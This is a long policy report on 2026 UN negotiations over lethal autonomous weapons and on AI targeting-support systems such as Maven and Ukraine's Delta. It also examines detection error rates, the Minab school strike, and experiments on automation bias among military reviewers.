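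Britain's original Brimstone missile could search a set area with its own radar and pick out armoured vehicles. In Afghanistan, however, the rules of engagement called for crews to identify each target, so the Royal Air Force adopted a version with an added laser seeker that let crews guide the missile to the target.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether practice in the war in Ukraine matches policy. A wrecked drone may show what its software could do, but seldom whether a pilot had marked the target. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, notes that public information does not always show how involved people were in particular attacks. According to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists believe that drones have struck targets independently in a few cases but that no army has deployed such drones widely.

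Ukraine has an interest in autonomy because Russian jamming cuts the links to its drones. Yet in November it was among the states that supported or could accept a new treaty protocol, according to The Guardian, as cited by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. These positions are compatible because the definition that negotiators agreed in September would not cover most drones whose pilots choose the target before the software takes over.

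### The elements agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. Its report is dated 4 September 2026, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, after the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed stopping the clock.

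The experts defined a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A United Nations transcript shows that on the last day of the final session, before the experts adopted their report, the chair put on record their understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets". The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined such a group, for example a particular formation. It covers a weapon that has been given only a class of targets and works out which ones to attack.

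The American directive uses almost the same definition, so the hour-long munition counts as autonomous under both. Both are also hard to apply to Tan's example of a swarm looking for tanks that have scattered from their formation. Another United Nations transcript records one delegation arguing during the drafting that the essential question is who determines the target, and that the moment of engagement should not matter. That approach would help exclude ordinary homing missiles, but it would not settle the case of the scattered tanks.

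The experts agreed that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the international law that applies in armed conflict. They also listed supporting measures, such as ways to reduce risk and bias, and affirmed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

The agreement leaves room for people to exercise control well before an attack. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. Italy's delegate described the final text as recognising control "exercised directly or indirectly". A commander who sets the area, the hour and the model of tank to attack could claim to have exercised control indirectly.

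Türkiye went further and put its own reading on record before the experts adopted the report. It said that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has. No other delegation replied at that meeting. If other governments share the Turkish reading, the elements add nothing to what the law of war already required of the munition's commander.

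Supporters of a stricter standard noticed when the draft's wording changed from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Cuba regretted that the text did not include "meaningful" control. During the final session, campaigners held a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", listed in the programme of UNODA, the UN disarmament office.

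### What negotiators took out

The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), shows how much more specific the agreement might have been. It had provisional consensus, but no part was final until the whole text was agreed. States were to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. They were also to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time or that it could destroy or neutralise itself, and that it could not significantly change its mission without human intervention.

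The draft used the word "should" for most of these measures, but it prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under that rule, a commander would have had to show that he could foresee what might happen during the munition's hour over the square.

Brazil told the September meeting that this prohibition had been dropped. Norway said the requirement for people to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets had been dropped too. France said experts still had to discuss limits on such changes, among other subjects. The omission matters for France in particular, because it has renounced weapons that rewrite their own limits.

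The final text also dropped ethical considerations, references to design and development, and the qualities of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). NATO members, including the United States, had endorsed the last three qualities for their own AI five years earlier. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not attribute each cut to a particular government.

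The American delegate explained the missing material differently, telling the September meeting that the group had run out of time to agree on how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified systems. Austria had complained earlier in the meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The Red Cross's proposed prohibitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons that target people directly. In a working paper for the final session, ICRC (2026) also recommended that all other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military objectives by nature.

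This restriction would allow attacks on tanks but not on a house that fighters have taken over, which is a military objective only because of its use. It would therefore keep autonomous weapons out of attacks that depend on the kind of judgement that went wrong at Basim Razzo's house in Mosul. Since 2021 the ICRC has also argued for limits on the duration, area and scale of these weapons' use, and for using them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

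The ban on targeting people would remove some of the hardest recognition problems. A weapon that never attacks infantry doesn't have to detect whether a man is surrendering or wounded, or distinguish a spade from a rifle. The ban would not protect a crew who surrender while standing beside their tank, so commanders would still need to limit where and when they launch the weapon. It would also be hard to verify, because an army could change a drone's software so that it attacks people instead of vehicles.

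The table shows how five of the standards apply to the munition that operates for an hour, when used in each of two places, and to a similar munition that targets infantry. The entries for meaningful human control use Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions.

| Standard | Tanks in an empty desert | Tanks in a town | Infantry in open country |
|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Permits after two approvals | Permits after two approvals, subject to the law of war | Permits after two approvals, subject to the law of war |
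| Meaningful human control | Permits if the commander understands the weapon | Probably forbids | Forbids unless the weapon recognises surrender and injury |
| China's definition of unacceptable weapons | Permits if someone can stop it | Permits if someone can stop it | Permits if someone can stop it |
| Geneva elements | Permit | Forbid if the weapon cannot comply with the law of war | Forbid if the weapon cannot comply with the law of war |
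| ICRC proposals | Permit within limits | Forbid if civilians are present | Forbid |

The law of war applies in every row of the table, so a launch that China's definition permits may still be a crime. Only the ICRC's proposals would settle the infantry case in advance, without anyone having to judge how well the software works. That is the main reason they appeal to people who doubt that armies will judge their own software strictly, and why states that expect the software to improve resist them.

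### Arguments for and against a treaty

Russia argues that existing law already covers these weapons. Its delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and claimed, much as the American working papers do, that autonomy could reduce harm. The law of war does apply to every weapon, and a commander who fires an autonomous munition into a crowded market breaks it even without a new protocol.

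Austria replied that without common rules each state will apply its own interpretation. The disagreements over control support Austria's point, since governments that all accept the law of war cannot agree on whether it requires a person to foresee the effects of each launch or whether control before launch is enough. New Zealand also wants a binding treaty, because a treaty would set common obligations and last longer than a policy that a minister can rewrite.

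The deletion of the rule on foreseeable effects is awkward for those who say existing law is sufficient. Brazil regards that rule as part of existing law, and if so, repeating it should have added no new obligation. Türkiye's statement suggests why some governments might still object. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its consent to the elements to imply that they state customary law binding on everyone.

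India worries about stigmatising new technology and impeding legitimate research, and notes that countries' security conditions differ. A state that expects to fight under heavy jamming gives up more by renouncing autonomous weapons than one with no hostile neighbour. This is a serious objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to the ICRC's proposals, which would still let an army use such weapons against tanks and radars.

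Singapore doubted the value of a treaty that the states with the most capable weapons refuse to join. The ban on anti-personnel mines is some evidence for both sides of that argument. Governments negotiated it in 1997 outside the convention, without the United States, Russia or China, and most of the world's states joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

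The UN human rights office also warned before the November conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. A treaty could reduce the number of factories making the weapons and give governments a reason to control exports, though it would not bind criminals.

### The mandate until 2028

Support for negotiations grew during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's parties.

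In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC counted 163 states supporting it, according to Anews. That is more than the convention's membership because every UN member can vote in the committee. No single state can block a resolution there, but the resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate.

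The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held every few years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 states supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Reuters reporting in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

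On 21 November the parties agreed to give the group of experts another two years. The group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The previous mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, only allowed the group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. The new mandate is a small advance because the experts may now draft the instrument itself.

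Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The new mandate covers how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, how states should implement it, and other possible measures. Governments that want no new duties could therefore support an instrument that only explains existing law and say that it fulfils the mandate. The American delegation had already suggested in September that states voluntarily exchange information about their own practice. Such exchanges could show how armies limit the time a munition spends in the air, but no army would be required to shorten it.

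Decisions in 2028 will still require consensus, so the states that refused a negotiating mandate can also block a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots has identified the General Assembly as an alternative. A treaty negotiated there could include the ICRC's prohibitions without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.

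## How software finds and ranks targets

Directive 3000.09 and the text that experts agreed on in Geneva leave out software that only recommends targets. Yet such software now does much of the work between a sensor recording an object and an officer approving an attack on it. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Ukraine has a system called Delta. In both, people still approve attacks, but they increasingly choose from targets the software presents.

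### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir joined soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The first software labelled objects in surveillance footage. The present system puts those labels on a map with other intelligence, suggests weapons, and passes requests up the chain of command.

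A Pentagon official said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget, and the services are expected to plan training and maintenance for it. Feinberg also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office. He wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD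 components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). That promise matters because the directive's testing rules do not apply to software outside a weapon.

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that Maven previously had no formal training because it was not a programme of record, but she thought its loose structure had helped it grow. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) wanted to see whether Maven would remain a tool that proposes targets for people to review or become one that commands forces. Outsiders may find it hard to follow how Maven's role develops. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that when the AI office changed its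 name and redesigned its website in the autumn, experts urged it to publish as much as it had before.

### From the sensor to the approval

Maven takes in satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and written reports. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. People still decide which regions to watch and why. Software can help by pointing a second sensor at something the first has picked up.

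**Detection.** A computer-vision model is software that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise certain objects. It scores how closely each part of an image matches, say, a missile launcher. If the score passes a set threshold, a yellow box appears around the object on the analyst's screen. The software thus takes the first look at the footage, which used to be a human task. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. In the launcher example, the software would put a box around the tarpaulin at 05:40. If the score fell just below the threshold, the analyst might never look at that street.

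**Fusion** means combining records of the same object from different sensors. A photograph, a radar signal and an intercepted call each has its own time, position and margin of error, and the software must determine whether they belong to one vehicle or three. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Software now does most of the collecting and copying, but analysts still have to judge whether the sources are reliable. They also need to know how the software joined the records, because if it wrongly attaches a fighter's phone call to a family's car, the combined entry looks better supported than either record did alone.

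A detection becomes a nomination when someone puts it forward as a possible target. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, showed that this takes a few mouse clicks. The detection then moves into a workflow for action. Analysts are still responsible for checking the label, though the software makes this faster.

The label does not show what goes on inside a building, which is what people got wrong about Basim Razzo's home. Software can suggest an answer from other data, as Israel's Lavender and Gospel did for people and buildings in Gaza, but it is then making an inference rather than recognising a shape.

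Maven also uses large language models, which can search documents, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS writes that Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions during the war in Iran. The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports a plan for Maven to start sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to military commands by June 2026. Under such a plan, the first person who could question a report would be at the command that receives it.

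Maven then lists the aircraft and other weapons that could strike a target and ranks them. This automates part of the weaponeers' work of comparing options and makes the comparison faster. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, users compared the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS says the same interface shows decision-makers where civilians are, but it does not list harm to civilians among the ranking criteria.

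Suppose a jet with a large bomb is four minutes from the launcher, and a drone with a small missile is 15 minutes away. The truck will probably stay for half an hour. The software lists the jet first if it ranks by time, and the drone first if it ranks by risk to the block of flats. Whoever chose the criteria has therefore influenced the decision before the officer sees the list, and the officer may not know those criteria.

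People still approve the targets. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But the process leading up to approval is now much faster. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to a March 2026 presentation by Stanley that CSIS quotes. Commanders also used to wait hours for new satellite images, which now arrive within minutes with possible targets already marked, according to Stanley in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The officer's legal duties have not changed, but software now assembles most of the case he judges, and automation bias may make him slow to question it.

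### The agents announced in June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps, such as searching several databases and writing up the results, without a person directing each one. In the workflow that Stanley demonstrated, a user looks at the map and decides which detection to pursue. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the new agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Suppliers include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra.

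The announcement says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That is accurate if selecting means giving final approval. But an agent that reduces 10,000 reports to three options has already made a selection, and the commander cannot choose an option he never sees. Analysts used to decide what deserved attention in the find step, and the agents take over much of that work.

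Doubts about the agents concern both their ability and their supervision. Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot reliably solve a problem that needs more (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). His argument applies most clearly to a model working alone on something like a flight plan for 50 aircraft. It is weaker for an agent that hands the calculation to an ordinary planning program, and weaker still for summarising reports.

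Supervision seems to be the more serious problem. A defence intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If an agent leaves out a report that a building is a school, someone can find the omission only with a record of what the agent read and discarded.

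### Ukraine's Delta

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It now combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that detect aircraft, and electronic warfare sensors. It also takes reports from allied intelligence and from civilians, who can send sightings through a chatbot. According to CSIS, Delta's developers added functions as troops asked for them, including live video with AI analysis, identification of friendly forces, and secure messaging.

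Much of what Delta is used for is coordination. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and units need to know whose drone is where. The software replaces many of the calls and messages they would otherwise need to find out. It also speeds up the search for targets, because AI can analyse the video while a drone is still flying. Attacks are still labour-intensive, because a pilot flies each drone and a commander decides whether to engage.

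Maven grew out of intelligence analysis, and CSIS judges that it still serves more to show commanders the enemy than to direct thousands of drones. Delta does more to coordinate the force. A wrong entry on a shared map can mislead any unit that relies on it, but more units can also notice and correct the error. A civilian's report can be more recent than any satellite image, but the sender may have mistaken a fuel lorry for a launcher or may be working for the enemy. CSIS gives no error rates for Delta's detections, so its account supports claims about the system's speed and reach but not about its accuracy.

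### Why a good detector can produce many wrong nominations

Suppose that cameras record 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. A detector flags 90 of the valid targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900 objects, or 99 of them. Only 48 per cent of the 189 objects it flags are valid targets, even though it classifies 98.9 per cent of all the objects correctly.

The reason is that there are so many more objects of the wrong kind. If *b* is the share of objects that are valid targets, the share of nominations that are right is

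0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

The table gives the results for the same detector in three places.

| Valid targets among 10,000 objects | Valid targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Nominations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

More than half of the nominations are wrong when fewer than about 1.1 per cent of the objects are valid targets. A detector that performs very well in an exercise full of tanks can therefore do badly in a city where one vehicle in a thousand is military. An accuracy figure means little unless the test had about the same mix of objects as the place where the force will use the detector.

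The mix can also change during a war. If an air force starts with the 2,000 valid targets in the last row and destroys 1,900 of them, the detector then flags 90 of the remaining 100 and the same 80 other objects. The share of correct nominations falls from 96 to 53 per cent, although nobody has changed the software. The true share would probably be lower, since the detector may also flag some of the wrecks.

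One remedy is to raise the threshold. If a stricter setting found 60 of the 100 valid targets and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the non-targets, 86 per cent of its nominations would be right. But it would miss 40 launchers instead of ten, which a commander whose cities are under missile attack may not accept.

A second source can remove most of the invalid nominations. If a radio sensor confirms 90 per cent of the valid nominations and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the others, 81 valid targets and about one invalid object remain from the original 189. This is the best technical argument for fusion, but it holds only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. Two cameras looking at the same tarpaulin may make the same mistake, and two reports that rely on the same old file amount to one source.

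Whether a vehicle is a valid target can depend on who is driving it and why, so testers may disagree about which vehicles are valid targets before they can measure how often the detector finds them. The calculations above assume that each object's status is already settled.

### Out-of-date records

Nominations can also be wrong because the software or its users rely on outdated information. On 28 February 2026 a missile attack on the Iranian city of Minab hit an elementary school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military target when it belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the site became a school, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds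 that made it easy to tell apart from the base in satellite images.

An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, that this tool had no link to the official target database. The fused data therefore lacked the correct information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), unnamed sources told CNN that the target-development platform had repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

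A better image detector would not have corrected the database. The rules on collateral damage require staff to warn the commander about imagery more than 90 days old, but even recent imagery may not help if nobody compares it with the recorded description of a building's use, which could be ten years old.

Software could help catch this kind of error. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News that a program could automatically check a target against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Under the Pentagon's unpublished 2026 doctrine, AI would also compare data from several platforms to check its accuracy. Such checks are easy to run and would suit schools and hospitals, which often appear on public maps, but would help less with private houses.

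### Changed conditions

A detector can also become less accurate when the scenes it processes no longer resemble its training images. Snow, dust, a new paint scheme or a decoy can all cause this, even when every record in the database is current.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes exercises with Maven in which an algorithm used by the 18th Airborne Corps, an American rapid-deployment force, performed worse as the weather changed. Soldiers worked with the algorithm's developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed them becoming less accurate.

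The loss of accuracy can be large. If bad weather cuts the detector's success rate on the 100 valid targets from 90 to 70 per cent and triples its false-positive rate to 3 per cent, it flags 70 valid targets and 297 other objects. Only 19 per cent of the objects it flags are then valid targets.

The soldiers could correct the fault because they noticed it and developers were working alongside them. Crews at war may not learn for days what they hit, if they learn at all. Retraining the model on new images helps with weather and camouflage, but it would not have helped with the school in Minab, where someone needed to update a record.

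### What the tests have measured

The most quoted evidence that this software saves effort comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps, and the most detailed comes from the U.S. Air Force's 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each two-week event, software teams built tools for the crews who direct air battles. The table gives the main published results.

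| Test | Task | Speed or staff | Quality | Civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th Airborne Corps exercises | Find, approve and strike practice targets | About 20 people, against more than 2,000 in an Iraq war cell | No figure for accuracy | Not part of the comparison |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to identified targets | Under 10 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | "On par" with people | None reported |
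| DASH 3 | Plan a series of linked actions | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% | None reported |

Probasco's team studied how the corps had built its version of Maven so quickly. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. A small part of their work compared staff numbers. With about one hundredth of the people, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history.

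The reduction in staff is striking, but the comparison is between an exercise and a real war, and Probasco does not publish the measure of performance behind it. The comparison also cannot show whether the smaller cell would wrongly nominate more or fewer civilian objects as targets. Maven is now more than two years older, so the study is a poor guide to what it can do today.

Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people split the decisions evenly at that rate, each person would have 72 seconds per decision and no time to check a colleague's work.

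In DASH 2, an Air Force experiment that compared people with machines, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. In one case only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, although an adjustment would have raised that to over 90 per cent. If only 70 per cent of 300 options were valid, an officer would have to watch for 90 invalid ones.

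A general on the team that ran the experiment said the plans the software produced in ten seconds were not necessarily "completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The times he gave imply that the software was about 96 times faster than people, whereas Breaking Defense (2025) put the figure at about 400. The gap may come from different ways of counting, and neither figure includes the time needed to weed out plans that would fail.

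In DASH 3, in September 2025, machines also clearly outperformed people on quality. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes how crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from seven teams in a simulated battle. The best tool scored 97 per cent, while people scored 48 per cent overall. The other tools may have done much worse than the best one, since Breaking Defense (2026) reports only that "at least one" algorithm made fewer errors than the humans. These were also initial results that the Air Force published about its own project, and staff added weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it.

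Even so, people scored badly. If half the plans trained crews produce under pressure would not work, a tool that proposes better ones could save lives on the attacker's side and perhaps reduce failed strikes. The experiment supports using such tools to draft plans that a person then checks.

The DASH 2 and DASH 3 results provide little evidence about the risk of killing people by mistake. In DASH 2 the software started with a target that had already been identified, so it could not make the kind of identification error that led to the Minab strike. In DASH 3 a plan counted as a success if it was workable and tactically sound, and a plan to attack a school could meet both criteria.

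Newer exercises have so far shown more about getting data to units than about accuracy. The Department of War reports that in Scarlet Dragon 26-1, the corps tested whether data can reach a unit on the move by loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while its crew received targeting data through Maven. The Air Force has also announced a 2026 series of DASH experiments.

Officials tend to cite the war in Iran instead. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before, and Stanley credits it with helping them strike 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers no measurement of either. The counts from Iran include any targets chosen by mistake, so they don't measure the accuracy of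 the targeting.

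## What human reviewers catch and miss

Armed forces that use software such as Maven answer worries about wrong target nominations by pointing to the person who approves each target. That reviewer protects civilians only if he or she can recognise a wrong nomination and stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes reviewers less likely to do so. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

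### What a reviewer needs

An approval is a judgement only if the reviewer could have found a good reason to say no. This requires independent information, time, competence and the freedom to refuse.

An officer who has to approve a strike on a vehicle under a tarpaulin might see a box labelled "launcher" and a summary that another program wrote from the same image. The summary does not independently confirm the label. The raw video, a different sensor or a call to someone who knows the street could give him grounds to disagree, but only if he has time to use them. He also has to know how to tell a launcher from a crane under canvas, and in what conditions the detector makes mistakes.

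The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of ethical skills through disuse "moral deskilling". An officer who spends years approving the software's choices may get little practice in making his own.

A reviewer's freedom to refuse a target depends on procedure as well as rank. If an officer must write a report to reject a target but needs only one click to approve it, approval becomes more likely. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an army could also instruct its staff to trust algorithms more than their accuracy warrants. Staff would then make mistakes because of the instruction, even if none of them were prone to automation bias. Some people may not want the freedom to refuse. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering",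 in which people defer to a machine, often without realising it, to protect themselves from guilt.

### How many errors get through

The detector in the earlier example nominated 189 objects, of which 90 were valid targets and 99 were not. The table shows what different reviewers would do with that list.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations approved | Valid targets approved | Approved targets that are valid |
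|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 90 | 48% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 79 | 90 | 53% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| Refuses 80% of the list at random | 20 | 18 | 48% |

The last reviewer stops as many wrong attacks as the careful one but shows no judgement. To tell whether a review works, a commander therefore needs both the share of wrong nominations that his staff refuse and the share of valid ones that they refuse by mistake.

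The time available for each target nomination limits what reviewers can catch. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total, which is 48 minutes per nomination if there are 100 but under five if there are 1,000. A reviewer with 48 minutes can compare old and new images, ask for another sensor and phone the analyst who wrote the entry, while a reviewer with five minutes can only read the entry and look at the picture.

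Reviewers can spend their time unevenly. If 800 of the 1,000 nominations look simple and get two minutes each, the other 200 can have 16 minutes each. But if staff use the software's confidence scores to decide which nominations look simple, the mistakes with the highest scores will get the shortest review.

### Experiments with aircraft silhouettes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The final article appeared in 2024, but the fieldwork was done in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the results are partly out of date. The design is still useful because Kahn and Horowitz later used it with soldiers.

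Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

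People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as well tested raised the rate by only about two percentage points, and making the picture harder raised it by three or four.

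Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. But their main measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and taking advice may be sensible for someone that unsure.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they scored only the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3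 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

The 92 per cent figure does not mean that cadets caught 92 per cent of the algorithm's errors, because some had made the same mistake before they saw the advice and did not have to change their answer to agree with it. In a targeting cell, a cadet who had made the same mistake would approve the wrong target and feel more confident about it after seeing the advice.

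The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the scored rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so they would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making helps to explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, identifying 77 per cent correctly during practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the test three years after the civilians. Fewer than half of those invited completed it.

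### Experiments with decisions to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that come closer to real targeting, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting decision-support system. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

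In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The team found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study.

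This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because a lower approval rate could come from refusing wrong targets, valid ones or both. It also does not show how soldiers behave under the pressure of a campaign. Press reports from Gaza described approvals in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably incorrect.

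In a 2024 Australian experiment, Dobos and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, which were correct in some clips and wrong in others. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees made the right decision.

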